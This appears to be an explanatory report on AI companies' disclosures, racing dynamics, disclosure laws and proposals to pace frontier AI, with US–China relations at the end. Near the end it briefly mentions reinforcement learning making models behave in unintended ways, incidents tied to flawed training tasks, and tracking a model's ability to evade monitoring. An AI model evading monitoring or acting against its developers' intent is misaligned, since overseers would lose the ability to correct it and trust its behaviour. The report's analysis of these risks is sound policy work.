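Until recently, companies also guarded their loss figures, because these show how good their data, designs and algorithms are. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that publishing them gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but argued that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response.

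The disclosures revealed hidden progress at both companies. OpenAI's chart included an unreleased model from November 2026, and Anthropic's included three, from August, September and November. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's November model scored well above Fable 5.2. The tie on Epoch AI's index was therefore only between released models, and either company may have been ahead internally.

Comparing the two companies' loss figures would not settle this, partly because the companies may divide text into tokens differently. Suppose their models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company divides the passage into 50 tokens, its loss per token is 2 and its perplexity is 7.4. If the other divides it into 40, its loss per token is 2.5 and its perplexity is 12.2, so its model looks worse only because it uses fewer tokens. Each curve is therefore better evidence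 of one company's speed than of the gap between the two companies.

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and urged Anthropic and Google to follow. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also hoped other companies would publish their figures. Kaplan's response shows that openness can be mutual, as in the models of repeated choices. But companies may have other motives for publishing such figures, since rapid improvement also impresses customers and investors.

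Rivals could also infer from these curves that spending reliably increases capability, and so come to see the race as more decisive than they had believed. If the rivals were already close, that could increase the pressure to cut back on safety. A rival that still expected the outcome to depend mostly on luck would have little reason to change its plans.

Companies can also show evidence to an outside evaluator without publishing it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. The report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. Rivals could read METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence.

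### The Mythos Preview warning

When Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, it restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders repair the affected systems. The company published summaries of the model's test scores, but sent details of unrepaired flaws only to the people who could fix them.

Ding's warning model starts from this announcement, but the laboratory in the model reveals only the danger, whereas Anthropic also published test scores. A competitor therefore did not have to infer from the warning alone that Anthropic had a strong AI model.

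OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Soon afterwards, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its own cybersecurity tools. The programme had been running since February, and giving defenders better tools can reduce danger, so the expansion was not necessarily a competitive response.

Researchers cannot tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. They would need to know what training and release dates OpenAI had in mind for its next models before 7 April, and whether it later moved those dates or shortened its tests. Even if OpenAI sped up, the cause could have been the warning, the test scores or something unrelated.

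In a race where luck matters a lot, a rival that learned about Mythos Preview would gain little by skipping tests, and the benefit to defenders would probably outweigh the added competition. In a highly decisive race, a rival just behind would have a strong reason to hurry, while one far behind might give up. Sending the details to defenders was sensible in either case, because it let them make repairs without giving attackers instructions.

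### The Navier–Stokes rumour

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The proof shows that the speed of a smoothly moving fluid can grow without limit in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence of how a company responded to news of a rival's progress. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. "Inspired by these rumors" and by a sudden improvement in its own model, OpenAI set the model to work on all the open prize problems. It later moved most of its effort to Navier–Stokes, where about 10,000 AI agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started.

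The rumour was wrong, or at least exaggerated. OpenAI later traced it to two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. When OpenAI contacted them to offer a joint announcement, it learned that they had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, but not Navier–Stokes. As with the missile gap, overestimating a rival's progress helped start a race.

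The two sides disagree about what else OpenAI learned. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that information about the pair's work reached OpenAI before its researchers wrote the prompt that led to the proof. Live Science reports that he was especially suspicious because OpenAI's proof also involved a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, an approach that almost nobody else he knew was using.

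OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that it had assigned different groups of agents to every version of the problem. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

If OpenAI learned only that somebody had succeeded, the episode is an example of the belief effect, but if it also learned about the approach, the catch-up effect played a part. Public evidence cannot establish which it learned. Nor can it show that OpenAI would have waited without the rumour, because OpenAI also had a much stronger model to test, which it gives as its other reason for starting.

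The case offers little evidence about safety, because a wrong proof would not have caused a disaster and OpenAI says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place. But it shows how quickly a company can redirect resources after hearing about a rival. In a race with a lot of luck, the main downside of such a response may be duplicated work. In a highly decisive race, the same speed could leave little time for safety tests, but it would also help a company respond if a rival broke an agreement to slow down.

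The dispute may also encourage secrecy outside the companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the central question is whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Scientists who think they cannot may share less, even with colleagues.

### Disclosure laws and their readers

Laws now require the largest AI developers to publish some information and to report other information only to officials. Rivals can read whatever is published.

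| Law | Information for the public | Information for officials |
|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | Safety plans and a report on each new frontier model | Serious incidents and summaries of the risks of using models internally |
| European Union, in force since August 2025 | A summary of the training data | Technical documents on request, and serious incidents |
| New York, due to take effect in January 2027 | Safety plans | Safety incidents, usually within 72 hours |

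California's law lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

These rules depend partly on how much computing power a developer uses. California counts a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting later stages such as reinforcement learning. If McCandlish's figures include those stages, some of the most capable models of 2026 may fall below that threshold. Caputo had warned that laws on frontier AI rely too heavily on the idea that larger pretraining runs produce more advanced systems. The European threshold for extra safety duties is lower, at 10²⁵, and the Commission can also designate models below it.

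California requires companies to report publicly when they release a model, so the reports do not reveal progress while the model is still internal. A hidden lead of a few months may not matter much if luck mostly determines who wins, but in a highly decisive race it may settle the outcome before the report arrives. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that such a reporting lag makes it harder for companies to sustain restraint.

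California's reports on internal use could reveal a problem earlier, but only officials receive them. This helps keep close rivals from learning that they are close. It also means that rivals cannot respond to a company that has secretly sped up unless officials act or announce what they have learned. In Ding's model, confidential reports have a clearer advantage for dangerous findings, because they help defenders with less risk of provoking rivals.

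On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and does not limit the speed of AI development.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each laboratory would gain as much as before from speeding up. In its main example, requiring every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent would still lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule on speed. The gap between these results would probably be smaller in a less decisive race, because laboratories would have less reason to hurry.

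### Proposals to pace the frontier

Support for slowing down began among employees. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people at AI companies had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatures, lists 533 people from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, including Pachocki. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down while safety research caught up, and the leaders of several rival companies supported the idea.

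*Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among critics who warn that government intervention could protect the profits of established companies. This is a serious objection to limits that newcomers must meet before they can compete. It has less force against a limit that applies only to the most capable models, although companies at the frontier would still influence where that limit was set.

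Any agreement needs a measure that rivals can check. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Companies could still use the rest of their computing power for safety research and for serving customers. Westover and Sheffield want to protect outside access because it spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. Doubtful cases would count towards the limit, so companies could not avoid it by renaming their research.

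Pachocki instead proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a series of limits, with new safeguards required before each step up.

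Kaplan supports shared measures but sees three problems with using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises them.

First, loss does not measure progress from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability scale, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

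Second, a company could avoid the limit at almost no cost by changing its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker.

Third, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make AI behave in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its training tasks contributed to recent incidents.

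Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a fixed limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same were true of the leading companies, the limit would still allow about 7 points of progress a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 14 now. Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over, especially if a limit led companies to concentrate on other methods.

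In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a limit that cut firms' speed to 52 percent of the maximum would keep them safe only if safety research could keep up with that speed. If safety research were slower, the limit would have to be stricter or also cover reinforcement learning.

Kaplan therefore also wants to track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica also argues that progress in monitoring and AI's role in building new models deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

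A figure for how much AI speeds up research would be especially useful for judging whether a lead could last, but it would also be hazardous to publish. If it showed the leader pulling away quickly, rivals might decide they had to act before it was too late. An outside evaluator could tell all the companies whether each was within an agreed limit, without publishing the exact figures.

How well these measures work also depends on how decisive the race is. If luck matters a lot, a company gains little from a small breach, so rough measurements may be enough to sustain restraint. In a highly decisive race, a small hidden advantage is worth much more, and companies need faster and more accurate checks. If a single breakthrough could settle the race permanently, the threat to resume racing might not deter anyone, and a limit would need outside enforcement.

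### The United States and China

An agreement between American companies would not bind developers in China. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a similar problem with openness, because findings that American laboratories publish for one another also reach foreign rivals.

The two governments have begun to discuss the subject. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

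A channel for reporting incidents is a good place to start because it lets the two countries warn each other without revealing how capable each is. Sharing capability levels would be a bigger step. It could correct exaggerated fears with little added risk if luck matters a lot. But if the race is highly decisive and the countries are close, then judging by the one-time models, sharing them could lead both to cut precautions, particularly because enmity may be higher between states than between companies.

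The models of repeated choices give more reason for hope, provided that each country can detect when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results for firms might also apply to the United States and China. They cite proposals to support cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Unlike a threat to resume racing, this could deter a country that expected to win before its rival caught up. But a government that overestimated its rival's progress, as the United States did during the missile gap, might carry out the threat by mistake.
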